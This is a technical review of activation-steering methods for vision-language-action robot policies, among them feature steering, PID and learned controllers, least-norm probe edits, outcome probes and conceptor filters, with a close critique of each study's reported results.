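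Swann and colleagues steered a simulated robot with two of the general features. They added the feature's vector at every token position from the tenth step to the end of the run. Feature 128 is normally active when the gripper is above an object and about to grasp it. With this feature added, the robot went to the right object on all three test tasks but then hovered above it without picking it up. Feature 1902 is normally active while the arm carries an object to its destination. Adding it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and in one run the arm pushed a basket out of the way.

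This is good evidence that both features influence behaviour in the way their activity suggests. It also shows the problem with a constant edit. The robot should hover above an object for only about a second, but an edit that keeps the feature on for the whole run keeps the robot in that phase, and the task fails every time. Swann and colleagues add that steering with many other features whose meaning was equally clear had weak or unpredictable effects.

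### Switching on reasoning after a failure

A fixed vector can be useful if applied at the right moment. The navigation study did this with AwareVLN, a policy that guides a robot through a building according to a written instruction. At each decision, AwareVLN either outputs a movement directly or first writes out its reasoning. In simulation, it reasoned in 12 per cent of decisions with its usual camera and 3 per cent with a lower fisheye camera like the one on the real robot.

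To get the reasoning back, the researchers took the difference between the mean activations for "reason" and "act", and added it at one layer while the model produced its first output token. They tested it on 306 decisions with the fisheye camera:

| Share of decisions with reasoning | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector | 20% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| Random vector | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

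The direction clearly matters here. A constant α is also less of a problem than it was with feature 128, because the edit only has to influence a single choice between reasoning and acting. The rest of the output follows from the text the model writes.

On the real robot, every trial started with the unedited policy, and a human operator switched on the edit, with α = 3, only after a failure. Success rose from 37.2 to 74.4 per cent, and the robot recovered from 59.3 per cent of the failures. These percentages are consistent with 43 trials, in which 16 succeeded without the edit and 16 of the 27 failures were recovered with it.

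Because the operator never applied the edit to a run that was going well, the second success rate could not be lower than the first. The 59.3 per cent is therefore the more informative figure, but it has no reported control, such as letting the unedited policy continue from the same spot or switching on a random vector instead. A robot that was stuck in a loop might sometimes have got out without the edit. The comparison with random vectors in the table rules out an accidental increase in reasoning, but it does not test recovery.

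### Why a constant strength fails during a task

Suppose an edit is meant to make an arm move higher. Let h be the gripper's height and h₀ the height at which the unedited policy would hold it. At each step the policy corrects a fraction k of any deviation from h₀, and the edit adds a push of b:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + k(h₀ − hₜ) + b

The height settles where the push and the correction cancel, at h = h₀ + b/k. With a push of b = 1 cm per step, the gripper ends up 10 cm higher if k = 0.1 and 2 cm higher if k = 0.5. A policy may well correct weakly while carrying a mug through free space and strongly while lowering the gripper onto the handle, so the same α produces a different height in each phase. A 2 cm shift may be enough to make the gripper miss the handle, so it can do more damage than a 10 cm shift in free space.

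Speed is also hard to control because OpenVLA computes each action from the current observation alone, and one image doesn't show how fast the arm is moving. No direction in a single activation can therefore reliably represent the current speed, although some directions may represent large or small commands. Holding a robot at a certain speed requires measuring its speed over several steps and adjusting the edit accordingly.

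### A controller for α

Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, do this with PID control, the standard feedback method in engineering. Their system is CTRL-STEER. It measures a quantity c, such as the height or speed of the gripper, and computes the error relative to a target c*:

eₜ = c* − cₜ

The controller then sets the activation of ten selected neurons to

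αₜ = K_P eₜ + K_I (e₀ + e₁ + … + eₜ) + K_D (eₜ − eₜ₋₁).

The first term reacts to the current error, the second grows while an error persists, and the third reacts to how quickly the error is changing. Babu and colleagues use K_P = 4, K_I = 0.5 and K_D = 1, and keep α between 0 and 20. For height, the target is twice the gripper's starting height.

Suppose the gripper starts at 1.0 m, so the target is 2.0 m. The gripper rises to 1.2 m to clear an obstacle and then descends to 0.9 m to grasp an object. Real movements per step are much smaller, but the arithmetic is the same.

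| Step | Height | Error | Sum of errors | Change in error | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 4.0 + 0.5 + 0 = 4.5 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 3.2 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 3.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.9 | +0.3 | 4.4 + 1.45 + 0.3 = 6.15 |

The controller correctly reduces the strength when the arm rises. But it increases the strength when the arm descends to grasp, even though the task then requires a low gripper. It has no information about the task, so it treats every descent as an error.

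The target makes this worse because Babu and colleagues chose a height and a speed that the unedited policy never reached. Unless the edit has a drastic effect, the error stays positive and the sum keeps growing. With an error of about 1 m, the sum adds 0.5 to α at every step, and α would reach its limit of 20 after about 32 steps, or 1.6 seconds. The paper mentions a control horizon of 20 steps, so the implementation may sum over a shorter window, in which case α would level off near 14.

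The choice of neurons is also odd. Babu and colleagues searched for neurons that match "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward", and kept the ten clearest matches. The PID version gives all ten the same strength, α, so if they include neurons for both "up" and "down", raising α pushes in both directions at once.

Babu and colleagues' second controller avoids some of these problems. It is a small network that sets a separate strength for each neuron, based on the neurons' activations, their most recent change, the previous strengths and the time elapsed. They train it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for height or speed plus a reward for completing the task. It can therefore learn to reduce the strengths during a grasp, but it needs new training for every task. Learned editors for drones use reinforcement learning similarly.

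### Results against constant steering

Babu and colleagues tested OpenVLA on four LIBERO suites of ten tasks, with 20 runs per task. The table averages their results over the four suites.

| Edit | Success, height edit | Mean height | Success, speed edit | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.79 m | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Constant, α = 5 | 70.8% | 0.79 m | 71.6% | 14.4 cm/s |
| Constant, α = 10 | 71.3% | 0.79 m | 57.9% | 14.1 cm/s |
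| Constant, α = 20 | 27.4% | 0.76 m | 1.9% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID controller | 71.0% | 0.79 m | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Learned controller | 73.9% | 0.79 m | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

The paper emphasises the contrast between the controllers, which preserve success, and a constant α of 20, which ruins most runs. But a constant α of 5 also preserves success, and both it and the controllers leave the arm about as high and as fast as before. There is therefore hardly any steering on these tasks for the feedback to improve.

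Babu and colleagues argue that averages hide the effect because the arm has to be low and slow while it grasps. They prefer the "area above threshold", which adds up the height above a fixed level over the whole run. On this measure, the PID controller scores 1 to 2 per cent higher than the unedited policy in each suite, which is much less than the variation between runs. A constant α of 10 scores higher than the PID controller in three of the four suites, with nearly the same average success.

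The measure also increases with run length, and failed runs tend to last longest. In a test with another policy, X-VLA, mean height fell from 1.041 to 1.020 m with a constant α of 20, and the height that the arm exceeded 5 per cent of the time fell from 1.140 to 1.073 m. Yet the area above threshold nearly quadrupled, from 162 to 627, while success dropped from 59 to 25 per cent. The most likely explanation is that the arm spent more time in failed runs.

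The speed controller's units are also unclear. The target is 30 cm/s and the typical speed is about 14 cm/s, so in these units the proportional term alone would be 4 × 16 = 64, and α would be at its limit of 20 from the start. But a constant α of 20 made almost every run fail, whereas the PID controller succeeded in 72.5 per cent of runs. The controller presumably used metres per second, which makes the proportional term 0.64. With the error summed over 20 steps, α would then stay around 2, weaker than any constant in the comparison, which would explain why the controller did no harm and had no visible effect on speed.

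In the speed experiment, the learned controller raised success from 71.4 to 76.1 per cent, a gain of about twice the standard error with 800 runs per condition. But Babu and colleagues rewarded this controller for completing each task, so it may simply have learned edits that help with the task. When they trained it from a random starting point instead of from the PID controller's strengths, success averaged 71.0 per cent, about the same as with no edit.

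Their best evidence for steering comes from pick-and-place tasks in SimplerEnv:

| Edit | Mean speed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 cm/s | 40.0% |
| Constant, α = 20 | 25.2 cm/s | 14.9% |
| PID controller | 18.9 cm/s | 45.8% |
| Learned controller | 21.4 cm/s | 48.9% |

Here the arm does speed up. The learned controller speeds it up about half as much as the constant edit does, but success rises with the controller and collapses with the constant edit. Babu and colleagues give no results for smaller constants on these tasks, though, and a constant α of 5 or 10 might also have produced a moderate gain in speed with little loss of success. The controller's advantage could therefore come from a weaker push on average rather than from feedback.

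Steering added little to OpenVLA's computing time or memory use. Without steering, a step took 187 milliseconds on average across ten tasks. Constant steering took 196 to 197, the PID controller 202 and the learned controller 209, an increase of at most 12 per cent. Height and speed are also easy to measure, since a robot arm can compute both from its joint sensors. For a quantity that no sensor measures, the controller would need to get its estimate of c another way, such as from a linear probe on the activations.

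## The smallest edit that brings a measured quantity into range

Buurmeijer and colleagues estimate the controlled quantity with a linear probe, so they do not need a sensor for it, as a PID controller would. When the estimate leaves its permitted interval, they use the same probe to compute the smallest shift in the activations that brings the estimate back to the nearest bound.

### Deriving the edit

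The probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation x:

ẑ = W·x + b

Adding an edit u changes the estimate by W·u, so the edit has to satisfy W·u = bound − ẑ. Many vectors do. Any such vector consists of a part along W and a part perpendicular to W. The perpendicular part makes u longer without changing the estimate, so the shortest edit has none of it:

u = (bound − ẑ) W / ‖W‖²

If W = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (1, 2), the estimate is 3 + 8 = 11, which is 5 above an upper bound of 6. Since ‖W‖² = 25, the edit is u = −5/25 × (3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8), a vector of length 1. The edited activation is (0.4, 1.2), and its estimate is 1.2 + 4.8 = 6. Lowering only the second number would also work, but it would take a longer edit, of length 1.25. If the estimate had been 7, an edit of length 0.2 would have been enough, whereas a fixed vector would change the activation by the same amount in both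 cases.

The formula comes from work on language models, where Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) used it in *LiSeCo* to keep generated text within limits on toxicity or sentiment. Their probes output a probability, so they convert the limit p to the scale of the weighted sum, where it becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). They edit many layers, and minimising the total size of these edits has no closed-form solution because each edit changes what the later layers compute. They therefore apply the formula at each layer in turn, which makes each edit the smallest for its layer but may not minimise the total.

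A VLA has one activation per token, often hundreds of them, and this raises the question of how to divide the edit. Suppose the probe reads the average over n tokens, and the average has to move by u. The individual edits uᵢ must then average to u, so each can be written as uᵢ = u + rᵢ, where the remainders rᵢ add up to zero. The total squared length is

Σ‖uᵢ‖² = n‖u‖² + Σ‖rᵢ‖²,

because the cross term 2u·Σrᵢ vanishes. The total is smallest when every rᵢ is zero, which means adding the same vector u to every token. With 100 tokens and a u of length 1, the total squared length is 100. Putting the whole change into one token would take a vector of length 100, with a squared length of 10,000.

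"Smallest" here means shortest in Euclidean length. Measuring distance relative to the spread of activations would give a different edit. A short edit can still change the action a lot if the later layers are sensitive to its direction.

### What the probes recover

Buurmeijer and colleagues train linear probes to predict the robot's state (the gripper's position, orientation and opening) and its actions (the changes in those quantities that the policy commands). They fit a separate probe at each layer and compare its error with that of always predicting the training average. They test π0.5 on LIBERO and OpenVLA on BridgeData V2, a large dataset of robot demonstrations, and conclude that linear probes can recover both states and actions.

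A good estimate doesn't guarantee that the policy responds to an edit. Pushing activations along the probe direction, one layer at a time, tested whether it does. In π0.5, the commanded wrist rotation and gripper movement changed smoothly as the push grew. In OpenVLA, the gripper command followed the size of the push less cleanly, and the rotation command did not follow it reliably. A push of a given size also had less effect in later layers, where activations have larger norms.

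### Tests on π0.5

Buurmeijer and colleagues compared the method with the unedited policy and with prompting in closed loop on ten LIBERO tasks, running each approach ten times per task. The limits required the gripper to be open or closed, the arm to stay above or below its starting height, or the speed to stay above or below the median in the training data. The edited policy kept the gripper in the required state almost perfectly and still completed over 90 per cent of the tasks. It also kept to the height limits almost perfectly, with a modest drop in success. The edit reliably slowed the arm down but did not reliably speed it up, much as Häon and colleagues had found with their "slow" and "fast" neurons.

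The height limits applied only to the first 15 steps of a run and the speed limits to the first 25, which is about a second in LIBERO. The limits were kept short so that the robot could still complete the task. The success rates therefore show that π0.5 recovers well from a brief constraint at the start, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform under a limit that stays in force while the robot grasps and places an object.

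The comparison also omits the simpler method of changing the command after the policy computes it. The command includes the gripper's opening and the arm's vertical movement, and the speed can be calculated from its numbers. Anyone who can read the command could cap these quantities without access to the weights. For such simple limits, the tests give little reason to prefer editing activations.

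The case for the method would be stronger if it were shown to meet requirements that no simple cap on the command can express, such as taking a mug by its handle. Buurmeijer and colleagues leave such features, including task goals and the relations between objects, to future work. They describe the added computing time as negligible, so there is little downside to trying the method.

### The guarantee covers the estimate

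The formula guarantees only that the estimate at the edited layer lies within the interval after the edit. Buurmeijer and colleagues define controllability more strictly, calling a feature controllable if an edit brings the feature itself into the desired range once the remaining layers have run. Whether the formula achieves this has to be tested. In the tests on π0.5, it largely did for gripper state and height, but not for high speed.

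The edit can fail to produce the intended behavior in several ways. The probe may be wrong about the quantity. The later layers may make little use of the direction W, as with a failure monitor, or they may recover the original information from somewhere else. Such recovery is possible in π0.5 because the action expert can attend to many layers of the backbone, including those before the edit. Even if the command changes as intended, the arm may be blocked or the object may slip.

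The same gap appears in language models, where no physics is involved. Cheng and Amo Alonso found that their edits put the probe scores into whatever range they chose in all three models they tested, but the text followed only partly. A stricter limit reliably made the text less toxic or less negative, yet even the strictest limit left some toxic and negative outputs. Only steering from English to Spanish covered the full range. They conclude that linear edits cannot always exactly control a property that can be decoded linearly.

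The guarantee extends to the output only if the probe is correct at every activation the model could reach, including edited ones. Probes trained on ordinary sentences did not always meet this condition on other kinds of text. For the language model Gemma, the average probability that the output was Spanish fell from 0.91 on familiar text to 0.61 on parliamentary proceedings and 0.29 on computer code, often because the model switched to French or Portuguese. For Llama, it stayed at 0.89 even on code. Buurmeijer and colleagues state a similar condition for robots, that the edited policy must not lead to situations unlike those in the probe's training data. This is harder to ensure for a robot, because the edit is meant to make it do something it would not otherwise have done. Recording some probe data with the edit switched on would be a sensible precaution.

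Cheng and Amo Alonso also noticed that their method worked less well on prompts that already had the unwanted property, and they recommend it for prevention more than for repair. If this carries over to robots, a limit on gripper height should work better when applied before the arm rises than when used to bring the arm back down.

### How an error in the estimate becomes an error in control

Suppose the true quantity in the example above is 2x₁ + 4x₂ + 2, while the probe computes 3x₁ + 4x₂. At x = (1, 2), the true value is 12 and the estimate is 11. The edit moves x to (0.4, 1.2), where the estimate is 6 but the true value is 7.6. The probe's initial error accounts for 1.0 of the 1.6 excess. The other 0.6 arises because the edit lowered the estimate by 5 but the true value by only 4.4.

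Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, derives this split for a controller that repeats its edit N times along a fixed direction. *ObserverBench* is a set of tests for whether an internal estimate is good enough for the decision it guides. It studies language models and small transformers, not robots, but the algebra applies to any linear probe. If ê₀ is the initial gap between the target and the estimate, the true gap after N edits is

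e_N = p^N ê₀ − m₀ − ρ(1 − p^N) ê₀.

The factor p is the share of the estimated gap that remains after each edit, and m₀ is the probe's initial error, the true value minus the estimate. The number ρ is the relative difference between the true quantity's response to the edit and the estimate's response. The least-norm edit closes the estimated gap in one step, so p = 0. In the example, ê₀ = −5, m₀ = 1 and ρ = −0.12, which gives e = −1 − 0.6 = −1.6.

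Repeating the edit shrinks only the first term. A controller can therefore settle with its estimate exactly on target while the true quantity stays off target indefinitely. An engineer can detect this only with a measurement that doesn't depend on the probe.

The formula also shows which errors are harmless. If the true quantity were 7x₁ + x₂ + 2, the edit would still move it from 11 to exactly 6, as the probe predicts, even though the probe's weights are 3 and 4. This is because the error in the weights is perpendicular to the edit. A probe only has to be accurate at the starting activation and along the directions in which the edits can move it. Small trial edits in both directions would test this directly, unlike average accuracy on recorded activations, which is the usual way to score a probe.

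Real networks are nonlinear, so Erramilli tested the formula on 12 small transformers, applying each edit after the first of two blocks. Over 15 steps, the predicted final error correlated at 0.95 with the actual error and had the right sign in 96 per cent of conditions. However, the part of the network after the edit was only mildly nonlinear. The layers of a VLA followed by the physics of a grasp may be much more so.

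Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, tested more directly whether better estimates give better control. He trained a small transformer on sequences of tokens generated by two independent hidden processes. The exact probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far is known, so he could measure the error of any estimate. He then tested ten estimators of the first process's state with the same controller and edit direction. Estimators with lower estimation error generally gave lower control error, with a rank correlation of 0.95. However, a linear probe sometimes gave slightly better control than the exact probabilities, presumably because it matched what the transformer itself represented.

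In another test, Erramilli deliberately mixed the second process into both the estimate and the edit. The squared error on the target still fell from 25.0 to 4.8, close to the 3.6 achieved with the correct estimate and direction. But the unwanted movement of the second process roughly doubled, from 0.037 to 0.079, which can't be detected from the target error alone.

Least-norm edits can also change quantities they don't target. If another quantity is V·x, the edit changes it by (bound − ẑ) V·W/‖W‖², which is zero only if V and W are perpendicular. An edit that lowers the arm may therefore also loosen the grip. To prevent this, one could fit probes for the quantities that should stay constant and require the edit to be perpendicular to their weights.

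A good prediction of the average effect can also lead to a poor choice of edit. An edit that lowers an arm by 5 cm on average may do so every time, or it may lower the arm by 10 cm half the time and do nothing otherwise. Erramilli found a case like this in GPT-2, an early language model, when choosing which attention heads to switch off to weaken an answer by a set amount. A more detailed model of the heads' interactions predicted average effects with 19 per cent less error, but the interventions chosen with it were no better, because their effects varied more from prompt to prompt.

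### A probe for what an action will do

A probe for a mug's current height is of limited use for deciding what the robot should do next. The height that matters is the one after the next movement, which depends on both the movement and the current state. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) build a theory on this point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*. The linear representation hypothesis, which comes from work on language models, holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, so one can read the concept by projecting activations onto that direction and change it by moving them along it.

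For robots, Jeong and colleagues let the reading direction depend on the action chunk A that the robot is about to execute:

ψ after A = x·γ(A)

Here ψ is the physical quantity and x is the activation. We ask whether some x and some rule γ can make this equation hold for every chunk.

One of their examples is a simplified vehicle with sideways position y and heading θ. It drives at speed v, turns at rate ω, and drifts sideways at rate θv. After a chunk, its sideways position is

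y + θS₁ + S₂₁,

where S₁ is the distance driven and S₂₁ adds up, for each bit of driving, the turning that came before it. Suppose the vehicle starts with y = θ = 0, turns at rate 1 for half a second and then drives at speed 1 for half a second. S₂₁ is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the vehicle ends up 0.25 to the side. If it drives before it turns, S₂₁ = 0 and it ends up straight ahead. The totals of driving and turning are the same in both cases, so the order has to enter the calculation somewhere, and S₂₁ is where it does.

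Each term is the product of a factor that depends only on the state (y, θ or 1) and a factor that depends only on the commands (1, S₁ or S₂₁). An activation that contains y, θ and 1 therefore allows a linear prediction for every chunk. The signature of a chunk is the list of these ordered totals, continued to three commands, four commands and so on.

Jeong and colleagues prove that this works approximately for a broad class of systems and for several quantities at once. For any desired accuracy, the state can be described by a finite list of numbers from which a linear probe can predict the outcome of every allowed chunk. They write the outcome as an infinite sum of state terms times signature terms and cut it off once the remainder is small enough. The proof requires very smooth dynamics and chunks that are short relative to the size of the commands. Contact, such as a gripper touching a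 mug, violates the smoothness condition, and many manipulation tasks fail at contact. The theorem also covers only what an ideal activation could contain, so it gives no reason to expect that training a VLA produces one.

To analyze steering, suppose the policy chooses among chunks at random, and the logarithm of each chunk's probability is, up to constants, the dot product of the activation and the chunk's signature. Moving the activation by α along the right direction then multiplies each chunk's probability by exp(αψ), where ψ is that chunk's outcome, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This shifts probability toward chunks with higher outcomes, so the average outcome rises as α increases, at a rate equal to the variance of ψ among the chunks, which can't be negative.

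With two equally likely chunks that raise a mug by 0 or 1 cm, the average lift is 0.5 cm at α = 0 and 0.73 cm at α = 1. It never exceeds 1 cm, because steering is limited to the chunks already available to the policy. In the vehicle example, with 671 possible chunks, the average sideways displacement rose from 0 to 0.134 at α = 4 and 0.255 at α = 8. For large α it levelled off at 0.688, the largest displacement of any chunk.

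No current VLA is designed to have a policy of this form. Jeong and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT, which always outputs the same action chunk for the same activation. Its variance is therefore zero, and they acknowledge that the steering theorem does not apply to it. Their experiment instead tests whether a trained policy has something similar to this form.

### Steering with and without the action head

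OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that predicts a chunk of eight actions at once. A small network, the action head, computes the chunk from the final-layer activations. Jeong and colleagues used one LIBERO task, in which the robot puts a white mug on the left plate and a yellow-and-white mug on the right one. They ran the policy from 50 starting layouts and saved simulator states during the runs. From each of 404 saved states, they tried the policy's own chunk and 31 variations on it.

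They scored the predictions on held-out runs by R², the share of the variance a prediction explains. Probes for the two mugs' current heights explained only 64 and 62 per cent of the variance in their heights after the chunk. Adding the part that depends on the chunk raised this to 95 and 96 per cent. Most of this gain does not require knowing the chunk, because a linear prediction of the change from the activation alone already reached 92 per cent for both mugs. It did so well because the activation largely determines what the policy will do and the variations were small.

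The steering results are more informative. Jeong and colleagues compared several directions at 20 held-out states for each of seven quantities, using edits of the same size, at most 4 per cent of the activation's length. The table gives the median change in outcome, in millimetres, from the strongest negative edit to the strongest positive edit. A positive number means the quantity moved the intended way.

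| Quantity | Best direction found by simulation | Outcome probe with action head | Outcome probe alone | Current-value probe | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper height | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.4 | −4.2 | 0.6 |
| White mug, height | 12.9 | 12.9 | 2.1 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, height | 11.6 | 11.2 | 5.5 | −2.1 | −1.0 |
| White mug, closeness to its plate | 12.3 | 11.9 | 7.6 | −11.3 | −1.8 |
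| Yellow-and-white mug, closeness to its plate | 12.4 | 12.2 | 9.2 | 3.5 | −0.2 |

Most studies train probes to predict a quantity's current value. The probe for the gripper's current height explained 94 per cent of the variance on held-out runs, but pushing the activation towards "higher" along its weights made all three heights lower. One explanation, which Jeong and colleagues mention but did not test, is that the policy compensates. If the policy is moving the gripper to a certain height and the edited activation represents the gripper as 2 cm too high, the policy would move it down. An accurate probe may therefore be the wrong one to steer with when using the least-norm method.

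The outcome probe alone does better but misses much of the possible effect, because it gives the direction in which the predicted outcome changes for a fixed chunk, while the edit works by changing the chunk. To account for this, Jeong and colleagues measured how the action head's output responds to small changes in the activation and combined this with the probe's prediction of how each change in the chunk would affect the outcome. The resulting direction nearly matched the best one found by simulation, and the quantity rose steadily with the size of the edit at 138 of 140 states. They had picked states where the choice of chunk made a large difference, so the effect will usually be smaller elsewhere.

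This direction could replace W in the least-norm formula, with the predicted outcome replacing the current estimate. The measured response was typically 1.01 to 1.26 times the predicted one, depending on the quantity, so such an edit would tend to overshoot somewhat. Finding the direction takes little compute in OpenVLA-OFT because only a small network, the head, follows the edited layer. Jeong and colleagues reran the head twice for each of 32 directions. For π0, the same procedure would take 64 extra runs of the action expert at 27 milliseconds each, or about 1.7 seconds per chunk if they ran one after another. Backpropagation would be much faster, but its computing time would still not be negligible.

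In closed loop, Jeong and colleagues recomputed the steering direction at each of six successive chunks, 2.4 seconds in total, and kept the steering strength fixed. In the run they illustrate, the gripper finished 11.8 cm from the white mug without an edit, 9 cm from it when they steered towards it, and 20 cm from it when they steered away. Steering towards the other mug brought the gripper 2.8 cm closer to that mug, but the robot still went for the white mug first, as the task required. They report no success rates for complete steered runs, so their results don't show whether the robot would still have put both mugs on their plates.

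## Filtering activations towards those of successful runs

A least-norm edit needs a target value for some quantity, such as gripper height, but developers often know only which runs succeeded and which failed. They could average each group's activations and shift the activations of new runs along the difference between the two averages, but this uses only one direction. A conceptor is a matrix that uses the whole spread of a group's activations, keeping the directions in which they vary most and shrinking the others.

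### From a covariance matrix to a filter

*Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* (Jaeger, 2014) introduced conceptors in small recurrent networks, typically of about a hundred neurons, that had learned several signals. Without a conceptor, such a network could not settle on one signal. Multiplying its state by one signal's conceptor at every step made it reproduce that signal.

To build a conceptor, collect N activations, subtract their mean, and stack them as the rows of a matrix X. The covariance matrix R = XᵀX/N describes how they spread. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues λ are the variances along them. The conceptor is

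C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. C has the same eigenvectors as R and multiplies the part of an activation along each one by c = λ/(λ + α⁻²). The number α is the aperture, which has nothing to do with the steering strength α of the earlier formulas. With α = 1, a direction with variance 9 gets a weight of 0.9, and one with variance 0.25 gets 0.2.

This weight is the value of c that minimises λ(1 − c)² + α⁻²c². The first term is the variation that the filter removes, and the second penalises letting anything through. A larger aperture α shrinks the second term, so the filter keeps more.

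Jaeger also defined logical operations on conceptors:

NOT C = I − C
A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

This soft logic does not follow all the laws of ordinary logic. For example, a direction with weight 0.9 in C has a weight of only 0.82 in C AND C, and distributivity fails.

In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) fit one conceptor to activations from successful runs and another to activations from failed runs, and combine them as "success AND NOT failure". (An unrelated method for language models has the same abbreviation.) The filter acts through a matrix that mixes it with the identity:

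h′ = hMᵀ,  M = (1 − β)I + βC

Here h is the original activation, C is the combined conceptor, and β, between 0 and 1, sets the filter's strength. Suppose a direction has weight 0.9 in the success conceptor and 0.2 in the failure conceptor. NOT changes the 0.2 to 0.8. AND then combines 0.9 and 0.8 to give 1/(1/0.9 + 1/0.8 − 1) = 0.73. At β = 0.3, the filter multiplies this direction by 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.73 = 0.92. The table shows three other cases.

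| Weight in success | Weight in failure | Combined weight | Multiplier at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.76 |

This arithmetic assumes that both conceptors have the same eigenvectors. In general they don't, and the matrix formula is needed.

### What the filter does to an activation

Only directions in the first row of the table avoid a large cut, and they are rare. On LIBERO-10, the average combined weight is 0.09 at the widest aperture and in the layer where the filter keeps most. At β = 0.1, the average multiplier is therefore about 0.91, close to the 0.90 that would result from shrinking every direction equally. The layers of π0.5 rescale their inputs to a standard size, which largely cancels a uniform shrink. This leaves a few directions mildly boosted relative to the rest, by a factor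 of at most 1/(1 − β), or 1.11 at β = 0.1. The later layers' contributions also count for a little more, because they add to a smaller activation.

The filter ignores where successful activations lie on average. Miao and colleagues subtract each group's mean before computing its covariance, which Jaeger did not do, and then apply the filter to activations that still contain the mean. If every successful run has the value 5 in some direction and every failed run has the value 1, neither group varies, so both weights are zero. At β = 0.3, the filter then turns 5 into 3.5, which moves a successful activation towards the failures. A mean-difference vector would increase the value instead. These conceptors can only use differences in spread, so experiments are needed to show whether they do better than mean-difference vectors.

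The AND step may also have a fault. It uses inverses, which do not exist when a conceptor has zero weights, and a conceptor fitted to fewer activations than there are dimensions must have some. This happens on MetaWorld in the version of COAST with one filter per denoising step, where 15 runs give about 150 activations per step, each with 1,024 dimensions. Jaeger's final definition uses pseudoinverses, which leave zeros at zero, and restricts the result to directions that both conceptors keep. COAST's pseudocode uses pseudoinverses without the restriction. For a direction with weight 0 in the success conceptor and 0.2 in the failure conceptor, the result should be 0, but the pseudocode gives 1/(0 + 1.25 − 1) = 4 in exact arithmetic, which would amplify a direction found only in failures. Rounding errors may prevent this by making the zeros slightly positive, and Miao and colleagues saw no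 numerical problems.

### The experiments

For each task, COAST starts with 15 runs of the unedited policy, labelled as successes or failures. Miao and colleagues average the activation over the action tokens at one layer, usually in the action expert. They test a "global" filter shared by all denoising steps, a separate filter for each step, and a version that uses the success conceptor without the failure part.

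The policies are π0.5, π0-FAST, GR00T N1.5 and Diffusion Policy, which produces actions by denoising without a pretrained language model. The benchmarks are LIBERO-10; MetaWorld, which has short tabletop tasks; and seven tasks from RoboCasa, which changes the kitchen, objects and lighting in every run. The comparison methods add either a mean-difference vector or a vector built from SAE features. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

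| Policy and benchmark | Unedited | Mean difference | SAE | COAST, global | COAST, per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 43 | 47 | 60 | 76 | 80 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 (9 tasks) | 62 | 71 | 76 | 84 | 84 |
| π0.5, MetaWorld (10 tasks) | 69 | 79 | 77 | 94 | 94 |
| π0-FAST, MetaWorld (10 tasks) | 71 | 71 | 79 | 82 | 79 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40 | 42 | 49 | 55 | 55 |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59 | 62 | 69 | 75 | 71 |
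| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32 | 36 | 42 | 45 | 46 |

The MetaWorld averages in the paper's text differ from those in the main table because the text covers all 26 tasks that Miao and colleagues steered, while the table shows ten of them. In the text, the average for π0.5 rises from 57 to 82 per cent, the same 25-point gain as in the table.

The conference abstract of *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* reports an average gain of about 20 percentage points in simulation. The global and per-step versions each average about 19. Reaching 20 requires taking the better version in each row, and the success-only version for π0.5 on RoboCasa.

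Subtracting the failures helped π0.5 a lot on LIBERO-10, where the success-only version reached just 63 per cent. On RoboCasa it made no clear difference for π0.5 or GR00T. In another test, π0-FAST had failed all 16 runs on each of four MetaWorld tasks, so there were no successes to fit. Filtering with NOT failure alone raised success to 38 per cent on one task, which is hard to attribute to chance. It raised success to 12 per cent and 6 per cent (a single run) on two others, and left the fourth at zero.

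On a real Franka arm, Miao and colleagues used a version of π0.5 trained on the DROID recordings, without further training on the tasks. The robot had to open a drawer, close a microwave and put a toy duck in a cabinet, in 15 trials each. They report an average gain of 40 percentage points, or about 18 more successes in 45 trials, which is well beyond chance. For the microwave, they had only one successful run to fit the filter on, and the success rate rose to 46 per cent. They did not test a random filter as a control in these trials.

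### Checking the gains

The largest gains come from partly trained policies. When fully trained, these VLAs rarely fail on MetaWorld or LIBERO, so Miao and colleagues stopped the training early to get enough failures. For π0.5, they used the weights after 5,000 of 30,000 training steps on MetaWorld and 2,000 of 30,000 on LIBERO. The jump from 43 to 80 per cent on LIBERO-10 therefore shows that a filter can improve an unfinished policy, which its developers could also improve by finishing the training. The fine-tuning baseline, which scored 40 per cent, doesn't test that option because it trains for only 200 steps on the policy's own successful runs. The gains of about 15 points on RoboCasa are a better guide to the value of COAST because the policies there were fully trained.

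The number of test runs is also in doubt. The appendix describes 30 new runs per task, but the entries for π0.5 look like results from 15. With 30 runs, about half the success rates should reflect an odd number of successes, such as 17 out of 30. None of the 72 global and per-step entries for LIBERO-10 and the 26 MetaWorld tasks reflects an odd number. A table caption gives 16 runs for π0-FAST on MetaWorld. The Diffusion Policy results do look like they came from 30 runs.

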